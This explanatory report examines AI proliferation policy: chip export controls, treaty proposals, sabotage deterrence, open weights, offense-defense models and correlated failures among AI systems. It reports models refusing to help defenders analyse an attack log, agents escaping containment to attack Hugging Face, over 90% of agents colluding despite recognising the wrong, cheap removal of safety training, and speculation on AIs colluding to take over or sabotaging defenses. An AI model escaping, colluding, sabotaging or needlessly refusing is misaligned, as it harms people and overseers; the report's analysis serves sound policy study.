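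Senators from both parties asked about sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that they also asked how many chips had reached China. Without a chip registry, any answer is partly a guess. Chinese developers may not need to smuggle the chips if they can rent time on them in another country.

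Export controls may still be slowing China down. Gomes cites 2025 data that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in the United States and 15% in China. Moonshot's shortage of capacity after K3's launch could also reflect a chip shortage, or a surge of customers. Even if some chips get through, the controls can limit how many large models a country can train and run. But a leak of 1% could supply many small groups that each need only a dozen chips.

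Very strict controls may also backfire. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which such controls push the excluded country to build its own chip industry sooner. Exporters would eventually have much less control, even if China took years to catch up.

### An agency to inspect and a treaty to stop

Belfield's design has four parts. First, governments would regulate large training runs at home. An international AI agency would set common standards, check compliance and help countries share the benefits, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants and promotes nuclear energy. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to export large numbers of advanced chips to any country the agency had not certified. Finally, the United States and its allies would run a joint project to build frontier models.

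As with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries would accept inspections in return for technology. Belfield expected the agency to consist of American allies at first and to exclude China, but a country that later met the standards could buy chips again. The plan relied on national rules, including American reporting requirements that President Trump revoked in January 2025, within months of the plan's writing.

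The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, wants to stop frontier development altogether. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had also called for a worldwide moratorium and borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI's version is more detailed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

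| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10<sup>22</sup> | Unrestricted |

The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half speed, they would need two weeks to reach the monitored level and about four years to reach the banned level.

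The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they would erode the computing limit as described above. If algorithms kept improving by a factor of 2.5 a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would fall below the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in about five years. Enforcing this restriction would be much harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, but an algorithm can be an idea in someone's head, and nuclear inspectors never had to stop physicists from thinking of more efficient bomb designs.

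Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, would hurt financial markets and would carry some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist. They still prefer it to a halt by one country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a domestic ban on any AI system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The ban's main weakness is that a developer might learn that its model fits this definition only after training it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence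 would have to approve advanced systems before deployment. The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress.

The United States and China would each need a reason to join an agreement on AI. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once Washington and Moscow could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. In September the American president and the Chinese authorities both dismissed warnings about AI from the heads of leading American labs, and governments that are unconcerned about AI have little reason to sign a treaty on it.

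### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states could restrain each other without a treaty. A state about to build superintelligence would threaten the others whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. A state that expected sabotage would not try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

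The sabotage could escalate in steps:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training data or weights, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly disable the cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data center.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

To keep this from turning into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to say in advance what would provoke it. They also want developers to build data centers far from cities and governments to allow inspections, so that nobody bombs a site that only runs chatbots. They argue that burying a data center would not help much, because it could take three to five times as long to build, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

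The plan resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear state deters an attack by being able to retaliate afterward, while this plan depends on striking before the rival has the weapon. Israel's bombing of the Iraqi and Syrian reactors is therefore a better precedent. Those reactors were visible targets at a recognizable stage of construction. An AI project may have no such stage, because a training run for the next commercial model can look like one for superintelligence, and each government would have to guess which model is dangerous.

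The bombing of Iran since 2025 is also a discouraging precedent. It wrecked the known enrichment plants, but the IAEA lost track of the uranium. An attack on a data center would similarly stop the work there without destroying weights that the developer had copied elsewhere. Rivals might be able to watch two or three large projects, but every additional developer makes a missed project or a mistaken attack more likely.

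Mutual sabotage would not deter terrorists, who have no large data centers to lose. To stop them, Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose export controls, better protection of model weights, and models that refuse to help with attacks.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover four problems: governing a new technology in its early years, competition between states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, provides examples of failed plans to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But most of the works on an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the model, and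 many authors advise against copying any one institution.

This verdict is that the comparison helps people think, which is easier to show than that the controls would work. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely or making recommendations. That was sensible for a review of lessons, but it probably excluded some writers who think there are few lessons to learn.

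Critics in outlets such as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists object that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas a nuclear weapon has one use. Belfield replies that the controls would cover only a tiny share of chips. This would spare most electronics, but the advanced chips that train frontier models also run services for hospitals, banks and millions of ordinary users. Inspectors would need to tell permitted uses from banned ones, and the tools for doing that are the least mature.

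Another common objection to nuclear-style controls is that AI is software. In a 2023 study of how nuclear arms-control agreements were checked, Mauricio Baker argued that verifying an AI treaty need be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already managed, if governments prepare the methods and institutions early and concentrate on chips. Belfield also points out that training a frontier model takes huge amounts of equipment and energy, even though the result is a file. These are good answers for new frontier models, at least until training no longer needs large data centers.

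A harder objection to answer is that AI has no single input that suppliers can withhold. A country cannot build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, but a developer with too few chips can partly make up for them with better algorithms, published research or answers from a rival's model. Restricting chips therefore does constrain AI developers, but less than restricting uranium and plutonium constrains countries that want a bomb.

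Each improvement in AI also brings some extra profit or military power, so a government always has a reason to take one more step, and no step is obviously the one to forbid. The Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on a clearer line, because a country either can or cannot set off a nuclear explosion. Negotiators can draw an arbitrary line for AI, as they did when they limited numbers of missiles. But unlike a fixed number of missiles, the AI allowed under a fixed limit would become more dangerous every year as algorithms improved.

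### Weights that are already public

K3 needs twelve H200 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s, so someone could run it outside any monitored facility without exceeding even MIRI's limit of 16 chips. Many smaller open models run on home computers.

Removing a model's protections against misuse takes so little computation that no compute threshold would catch it. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model with ten examples, for less than 20 cents, using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. When a model's weights are open, nobody can monitor whether users are removing its protections.

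New chips could protect the weights of future models. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a system in which chips encrypt the weights during training, and only approved chips can decrypt and run them. A thief would get a useless file, and a developer could not publish a working model without permission. The system would take one to five years to develop, which is too late for K3, and it would not stop a developer from misusing its own model.

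Limits on chips can still restrict how many copies of a public model one group runs at once, which matters for an attack that needs thousands of AI agents. They do much less against someone who needs one copy and a few weeks of advice on making a pathogen. For models that are already public, governments have to rely on other defenses, such as screening DNA orders, repairing software and using AI to find attackers.

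## How competing AI systems are supposed to check each other

Supporters of wide access expect AI itself to supply many of these defenses if enough people have it. In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side often has more skill and money. Similarly, he argues, someone with the only superintelligent hacker could break into almost any computer system, but if everyone had one, owners would use it to repair their systems.

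Zuckerberg doubts that any AI could be good for everybody, since people want conflicting things and a single system would have to favor some values over others. He relies instead on defenders having more resources. Police forces and armies can afford more compute than a criminal, so they can get more work out of the same model. In an open letter signed in July, Microsoft and other companies add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that depending on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

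On Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025, Huang described how the systems would watch one another. He compared it to cybersecurity, where companies that compete for customers still warn each other about break-ins and share patches. If one company's AI did something surprising, other companies' AIs would examine it. *What Cybersecurity Teaches Us About Surviving AI* (Security Business, 2026) quotes him as saying "my AI looks at your AI". *AI Is Becoming Safer, Not Scarier, Nvidia CEO Tells Joe Rogan* (Ticong, 2025) also reports his view that progress moves "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead", which leaves little room for one system to get far ahead of the others. Huang's example depends more on cooperation than on rivalry, though, and a developer may hesitate to tell its competitors that its AI has gone wrong.

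David Brin, a physicist and science fiction author, proposed a more formal arrangement in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He argued that only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems cheating, so people should reward them for exposing one another, for instance with extra memory or processing power. Each would need a registered identity tied to specific hardware, so that others could hold it responsible, and people and companies would refuse to deal with any AI that lacked one. Brin modeled the arrangement on courts, markets and science, where rivals have a reason to find each other's errors. Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that it may be hard to keep the systems separate enough to compete sincerely. He also wrote that someone has to make the rules, because competition without them soon collapses.

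The most detailed version of this argument comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which one AI outgrows all the others and, in one of the two endings, kills nearly everyone in 2030 with a dozen engineered diseases. Buterin objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. If the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors. The defenses would not have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk it on an attack that was likely to fail at least partly.

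For this kind of mutual checking to work, several things have to be true:

- The systems are close enough in strength that the others can resist the strongest.
- Defending is at least as easy as attacking.
- Defenders notice an attack and stop it before the damage is done.
- AI systems do what their owners want.
- The systems do not all fail in the same way at once.

Whether separately built systems fail independently is a large question in itself. The other conditions are easier to test one at a time.

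### How close the systems have to be

How much the four-month average lag of open models matters depends on the speed of progress. If some capability, such as the number of software flaws a model can find in a day, doubles every *d* months, a leader who is *L* months ahead has

2<sup>*L*/*d*</sup>

times as much of it. A four-month lead is worth a factor of 1.3 if the doubling takes a year, 2 if it takes four months, and 16 if it takes one month. Developers could therefore stay the same number of months apart while the leader pulled far ahead in strength.

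Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, raised this problem in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He thought that a six-month lead would probably be too large once AI was speeding up AI research, and he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could improve itself, replied that six months might not be decisive, because a takeover and the defenses against it would both require years of physical construction. That answer is reasonable if the attacker needs factories, but weaker if the attacker needs only to hack the defenses or persuade people not to build them.

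Zuckerberg makes a larger concession himself. An AI that improves itself might, he writes, learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's compute. The fraction is easy to work out. If a system gets *k* times as much from its compute as the others do, it outweighs all of them together once its share of the world's compute exceeds

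1 / (*k* + 1).

That is just under 1% at *k* = 100, 9% at *k* = 10, and a third at *k* = 2. Several developers already have, or could build, more than 1%.

Zuckerberg proposes that Meta and others build enough compute to keep up in self-improvement while reserving a large majority of it for people's own purposes. But reserving 99% would not be enough if the remaining 1% ran a system 100 times as efficient and the improvement stayed there, so the plan works only if such improvements reach everyone else quickly. He also suggests that several developers might achieve self-improvement at around the same time and check each other, though he sees no clear reason to expect their systems to be benevolent.

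His argument is stronger when he warns about developers that train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Rivals cannot prepare for a model they do not know about. But a rule against this would require someone to inspect the developers, and competition alone does not create an inspector.

### When more effort helps the defender

The offense-defense balance describes whether a capability given to everyone helps attackers or defenders more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that this balance can change as both sides put in more effort. A wall along half a border does little good, because invaders can go around it. A complete wall costs twice as much but is far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of its cost, and the German army exploited the gap in 1940.

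Software has gaps too. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them and a defender finds *D*, each at random, and the defender patches whatever it finds. The number of flaws that the attacker knows and the defender has missed, called zero days, is on average

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*,

as long as neither side finds more than *N*. For a program with 10 flaws and two equally capable sides, this gives:

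| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so better tools give the attacker more flaws to exploit. Later, the defender has found so many that few are left to exploit, and the attacker has to find more flaws to get one the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and the defender has found five, an attacker needs to find only two to expect one zero day, but needs to find all ten if the defender has found nine.

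Better AI acts like extra effort on both sides, so the model predicts that giving everyone a stronger flaw-finder could make software less safe for a while but safer in the end. For the long run, Buterin predicts that developers will use AI to find every flaw before they release their code. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute is more worried about the transition. In *Balance of terror*, his reply to Zuckerberg published by Open Forum, he wrote that even if a stable balance exists, the world might first go through a period of "carnage" that prevents it from reaching that balance.

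A head start for defenders could avoid the worst of that period. Suppose the attacker and defender can each find two of the ten flaws, which gives the attacker an expected 1.6 zero days. If only the defender gets a better model and finds eight flaws, that number falls to 0.4. It rises back to 1.6 when the attacker gets the same model, but never reaches the 2.5 in the table's middle row. This is an argument for spreading a capability in stages.

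In their model, Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, but programmers write new code every day, and the AI tools that help them can introduce flaws of their own. They also made no distinction between finding a flaw and fixing it on every computer.

### What has happened in software so far

In a contest run by the US military's research agency DARPA, AI found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). If an attacker's tool also found 77%, independently of the defender, the attacker would have about 30% of the planted flaws left to exploit (0.77 × 0.39). If it found exactly the same flaws as the defender, the attacker would have only the 16% that the defender had found but not patched. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender also benefits when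 both sides find the same flaws. Defenders can therefore benefit in this respect if everyone uses similar AI, though similar systems may also share weaknesses.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports 23 contests between AI agents in which each side had to keep its own services running while the other tried to break in. The defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while the attacking agents got initial access in 28.3% of cases. The defenders' advantage was no longer statistically significant when a defense counted only if it also kept the service available, or only if it prevented every intrusion. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to show that the two sides are equal. The results do count against the idea that attackers always win.

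A contest also removes some of the attacker's usual advantages. Outside a contest, an attacker can fail repeatedly and keep trying, while a hospital cannot install an unreliable patch on life-support machines. Defenders also have some advantages, since most attacks take several steps and each step is a chance to notice the intruder.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding security flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the large American technology firms in the project with Chinese and Russian firms outside it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited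 within a month fell by about two-thirds.

That last share fell only because the firms disclosed many more flaws, most of which nobody exploited. The number of exploited flaws did not change. Publishing so many flaws could have given attackers a list of targets, but Mosk found no sign that it did. The study supports the claim that AI can help defenders. But these defenders got the model before the public did, so the study supports a restricted first release at least as much as it supports giving everyone the model at once.

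Chinese and Russian firms did not get that help, and neither did most small organizations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how organizations with little money and old computer systems cannot use AI defenses even as their attackers get better AI. A whole country can end up in the same position if it cannot afford the best models or another government blocks its access to them. Free open-weight models would lower the cost, but they would not supply the staff to install patches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that critical industries lack standard ways to check whether an AI tool is reliable enough to use, a check that attackers can skip.

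### Biology, where defense is slow

Amodei fears, partly because of Covid-19, that an attacker could turn a virus into a weapon long before defenders were ready. In his July reply to the open letter, on Anthropic's site, he cited Operation Warp Speed, the American program that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use, as a sign that defense takes years even in the best case. He worried that the attacker might need only a capable model and widely available materials.

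Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but the first American authorization of any Covid vaccine came eleven months later. Testing and manufacturing took up most of the time between, so better AI would have saved little time at the design stage. Meanwhile, if cases double every five days and nothing slows them, there are about a million times as many after 100 days.

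Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work, but their conditions suggest why biological attacks are harder to defend against than software attacks. In their model, the defender eventually wins because it can cover every point of attack, and the attacker gains nothing at a fully covered point. A software company can remove a flaw from every copy of a program that installs the update, but a vaccine protects only the people who take it, and mostly against the disease it was made for, so an attacker can choose a different one.

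Buterin would rely on measures that work against almost any airborne disease. Better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut transmission by a factor of four. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it by a factor of three, and a general boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the combined measures would reduce even measles to at most one new case per existing case, and it would stop spreading.

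The result depends heavily on how many people the measures reach. If each measure reached only half of the transmission it was meant to prevent, the factors would shrink to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, which multiply to 2.9. Someone with measles would then still infect four to six others. Buterin grants that his measures may be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world. He also grants that they would work only if local authorities rather than one central AI control physical security, the attacker cannot hack everyone's defenses at once, and people have not been talked out of defending themselves.

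Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubted that anyone would build such defenses beforehand. In the discussion that Kokotajlo opened, he asked why nobody had already made an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He added that even Covid had not led to large investments in fast defenses against the next pandemic. His objection is about governments and markets more than technology, and more AI in more hands would not obviously fix the problem.

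Zuckerberg treats biology separately as well. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cybercrime. He would restrict dangerous materials, speed up the approval of treatments, and change course if harmful cases began to appear. Wroe saw this as an admission that the strategy cannot be very reliable for other uses, since the most dangerous one needs an exception. That does not quite follow, because patches give software a defense that biology lacks. But for pathogens, Zuckerberg does rely mostly on controlling physical goods, as nuclear regulators do, and very little on people's AI systems checking one another.

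### The chance of at least one disaster

Suppose that *n* people or organizations have an AI that could help cause a disaster. Each has a chance *p* of attempting one in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and a share *q* of attempts gets past society's defenses. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is

1 − (1 − *pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose *p* is one in a million, an invented figure, and there are initially no defenses, so *q* = 1.

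| Actors (*n*) | Chance of a disaster each year if *q* = 1 | *q* needed to keep the chance at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 billion | Almost certain | 1 in 100 million |

Going from ten actors to a million makes a disaster more likely than not, even though each actor is as trustworthy as before. To keep the risk the same, the share of attempts that get past defenses would have to fall by a factor of 100,000. The balance-of-power argument is in effect a claim that the people who gain access will include enough defenders to reduce this share, *q*, at least as fast as the number of actors, *n*, grows.

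In software, a million extra users might improve defenses a great deal, because one person who finds a flaw can protect everyone who installs the patch. Air filters and ultraviolet light in buildings could also suddenly have a large effect, because an outbreak dies out once each case leads to fewer than one other. But publishing a model's weights raises *n* within days, while refitting the world's buildings would take years, and *q* would hardly change in that time.

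The calculation is biased against wide access in one way. It gives every actor the same *p*, but a government or company that held powerful AI almost alone might be more tempted to abuse it. In other ways the calculation favors wide access too much. A million actors include some people who want to do as much harm as possible, and those people account for most of the average. A loyal AI would help them too, unless its developer had built in misuse protections that they could not remove.

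How much "at least one" matters depends on the harm. A society can absorb a successful fraud and learn from it. *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a reply to Zuckerberg in the technology newsletter Platformer, complains that he never explains how his approach would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. This is the strongest objection to his essay. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Zuckerberg's plan to adjust once harmful cases appear makes sense for harms that start small, but the first engineered pandemic might not start small.

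Wroe compared universal access to handing 8.3 billion people very big guns and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad. He added that strategists spent careers working out how to keep a nuclear balance stable with essentially two players. The gun comparison fits biology better than software, where a model that finds a flaw can often write the patch as well.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, which was an early test of AI against AI. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks to measure how well they hacked. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of them was an internal research prototype it never intended to release.

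Using AI to sort through security alerts helped Hugging Face notice the intrusion. The company then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the attackers had done. Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus and Fable refused to help, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards did not distinguish between investigators and attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing developer Z.ai, on its own computers. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen passwords or attack data left its computers.

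Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of model got more attention than the attack. Sherman (2026) noted in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese one had helped with the defense, an awkward result for American policy. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the incident proved that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

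Supporters of wide access can fairly claim that the defenders did not need the best model to investigate an attack by models that were probably stronger than the one they used. They can also fairly claim that the investigation would have been slower, when speed mattered most, if only closed models had been available. Zuckerberg slightly overstates the case when he writes that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities. The company itself says it used GLM to analyze the log.

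The same events also support the other side. The defense worked only after the attackers had spent a weekend moving through several internal systems and collecting passwords. These attackers wanted information about a test, but attackers who wanted to destroy data might have done so in that time. They could also have used GLM without anyone monitoring them. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on closed models, and it advised defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

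Defenders can also get a model that will help them without anyone publishing weights. By July 28, OpenAI had added Hugging Face to a program that gives approved security teams access to its models for this kind of work. If Hugging Face had had that access two weeks earlier, the refusals might not have mattered. But approval takes time, and a small company may not have applied before it is attacked. More broadly, Wroe complains that Zuckerberg offers a choice between giving superintelligence to everyone and leaving it to a few powerful institutions, when elected governments could regulate access instead. Vetted access for defenders is one example of that alternative.

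The attack also began at a developer that had strong reasons to contain it. After the investigations in August, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that developers could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments. If more developers tested models of this kind, such an attack could start in more places.

### Whose side the systems would take

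Brin and Huang both assume that one AI would report or resist another that misbehaved. The agents in the July attack did neither. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on a secret message board at the height of the attack joined in, although they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. They joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

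This is a bad sign for mutual checking, but it was not a fair test because all of the agents came from OpenAI, many faced the same impossible assignments, and nobody had offered them a reward for reporting the others. Brin proposes separate systems with separate interests. Developers could test this cheaply by putting agents from different companies together, rewarding some for exposing cheats, and counting how often those agents did so.

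Zuckerberg thinks the market will make AI systems loyal to their users. He argues that people will not trust an agent with their private affairs if it works against them, so by the time billions of people use and scrutinize such agents, developers will have solved how to align them with their users. But users can judge an agent only by the behavior they see. They can know that it plans good meals and answers email sensibly without knowing what it would do if it found a way to take over the computers it runs on.

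Kokotajlo argued that a balance among AI systems protects people only if at least one of the leading systems is really on their side. He thought this unlikely in a race, because making a system trustworthy would probably set its developer back by more than three months, the gap he considered safe. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, added that several untrustworthy superintelligences might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. A third participant suggested that one of these systems might offer people a better deal in return for help against the rest. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could not enforce such a deal or even check that it was real.

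If AI systems design the defensive filters, tests and vaccines, systems that wanted to take over could design bad ones. Davidson suggested that human experts could draw up their own list of the 50 most promising defensive projects and check whether the AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo expected the result to be too ambiguous to act on, because a developer that trusted its AI could always find an innocent reason for a missing project. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, thought Buterin's picture needed many more independent powers than *AI 2027* allows. He was not sure that even hundreds or thousands of leading developers would be enough, because they would all be training AI with similar methods on similar data.

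## Do independently built AI systems fail independently?

Demski's worry about similar methods and similar data concerns common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a source. An aircraft's two engines, for example, burn fuel from the same delivery and fly through the same air. If each engine failed on one flight in 100,000, for unrelated reasons, both would fail on only one flight in ten billion. In January 2009, a flock of geese knocked out both engines of a US Airways jet leaving New York, and the pilots had to land it in the Hudson River. Before 2008, banks made the mistake of assuming that mortgage borrowers would default for unrelated reasons, which made a bundle of a thousand loans look much safer than one loan. Then house prices fell across the United States, and many borrowers defaulted together.

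The balance-of-power argument depends on some AI systems still working when others fail, just as a plane's second engine has to work when the first one fails. The more failures the systems share, the less safety each extra system adds.

### Why adding systems stops helping

Reliability engineers have a simple formula for this, the beta-factor model. Suppose that each of *n* systems misses a dangerous event with probability *p*, and that a fraction *b* of those misses has a shared cause that makes every system miss. The chance that all of them miss is about

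*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The left-hand term is the shared part, which does not depend on the number of systems. The rest is the chance that every system misses for its own reasons, and it shrinks quickly as systems are added. If each system misses 10% of the time, the chance that all of them miss is:

| Systems | *b* = 0 | *b* = 0.01 | *b* = 0.05 | *b* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
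| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

Five independent systems all miss the same case about once in 100,000 cases. If they share a fifth of their misses, they all miss about 2,000 times as often, and the rate never falls below 2%, however many systems are added. If they share 1% of their misses, all five still miss together about 100 times as often as independent systems would. Adding a second system helps a great deal in every column, but adding a tenth does almost nothing unless the shared fraction *b* is tiny.

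The formula is too pessimistic if a shared cause disables most of the systems but spares one or two. It is too optimistic about attackers because it treats misses as random. An attacker who finds one trick that fools every system can keep using it.

### What rival developers share

Rival developers train their models on much of the same public internet text. Nearly all of them use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and then train the model further to give answers that people or automated graders rate highly. Most use Nvidia's chips and PyTorch, a free software library, although Google has its own chips and library. Researchers change employers and take their methods with them. Developers also train models on the outputs of other developers' models, a practice called distillation. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, cites evidence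 that models from different families act alike because of shared training text, distillation, and similarities in how developers shape their behavior.

These shared inputs cause different kinds of failure. A flaw in a chip or a library could let one attacker into many developers' computers at once, even if their models had little in common. Many models trained on the same text can learn the same falsehood, and shared training methods could give them the same bad habit, such as pleasing the grader instead of doing the task. If a government subsidized ten new developers, they might still use the same chips, library and text as existing ones.

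### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers once hoped to make programs reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 programmers at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

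*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using models from several developers and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program good enough to enter the main test of a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

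Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. No group of three failed more than 419 times, and in each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on exactly 419 inputs. These were probably the same inputs, which would mean that voting removed the programs' individual mistakes and left the shared ones.

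A broader test gave a similar result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five solutions from a mix of models raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five solutions came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement, so mixing models was well worth doing.

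### Models that give the same wrong answers

Two good models often agree because both are usually right, so researchers look at the questions both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and the other from 349. Among the 71 models, when two both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among the 349, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

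Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for an interview. If the choices were unrelated, all 20 employers would reject only 0.3% of applicants (0.75<sup>20</sup>), but in the simulation they rejected about 20%. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so competent judges would have rejected them even when working independently.

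The agreement figures have the same problem. Models that have nothing in common could all miss a question because it is hard or has a tempting wrong answer. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier study, reanalyzed that study's data with a separate difficulty level for each question. Much of the excess similarity vanished, and some pairs of models looked slightly less alike than chance would predict.

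But Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If the whole industry had the same blind spots, those could look like hard questions. When they included only OpenAI's models, the models appeared almost unrelated, and the similarity emerged only as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the questions were hard or the models shared blind spots.

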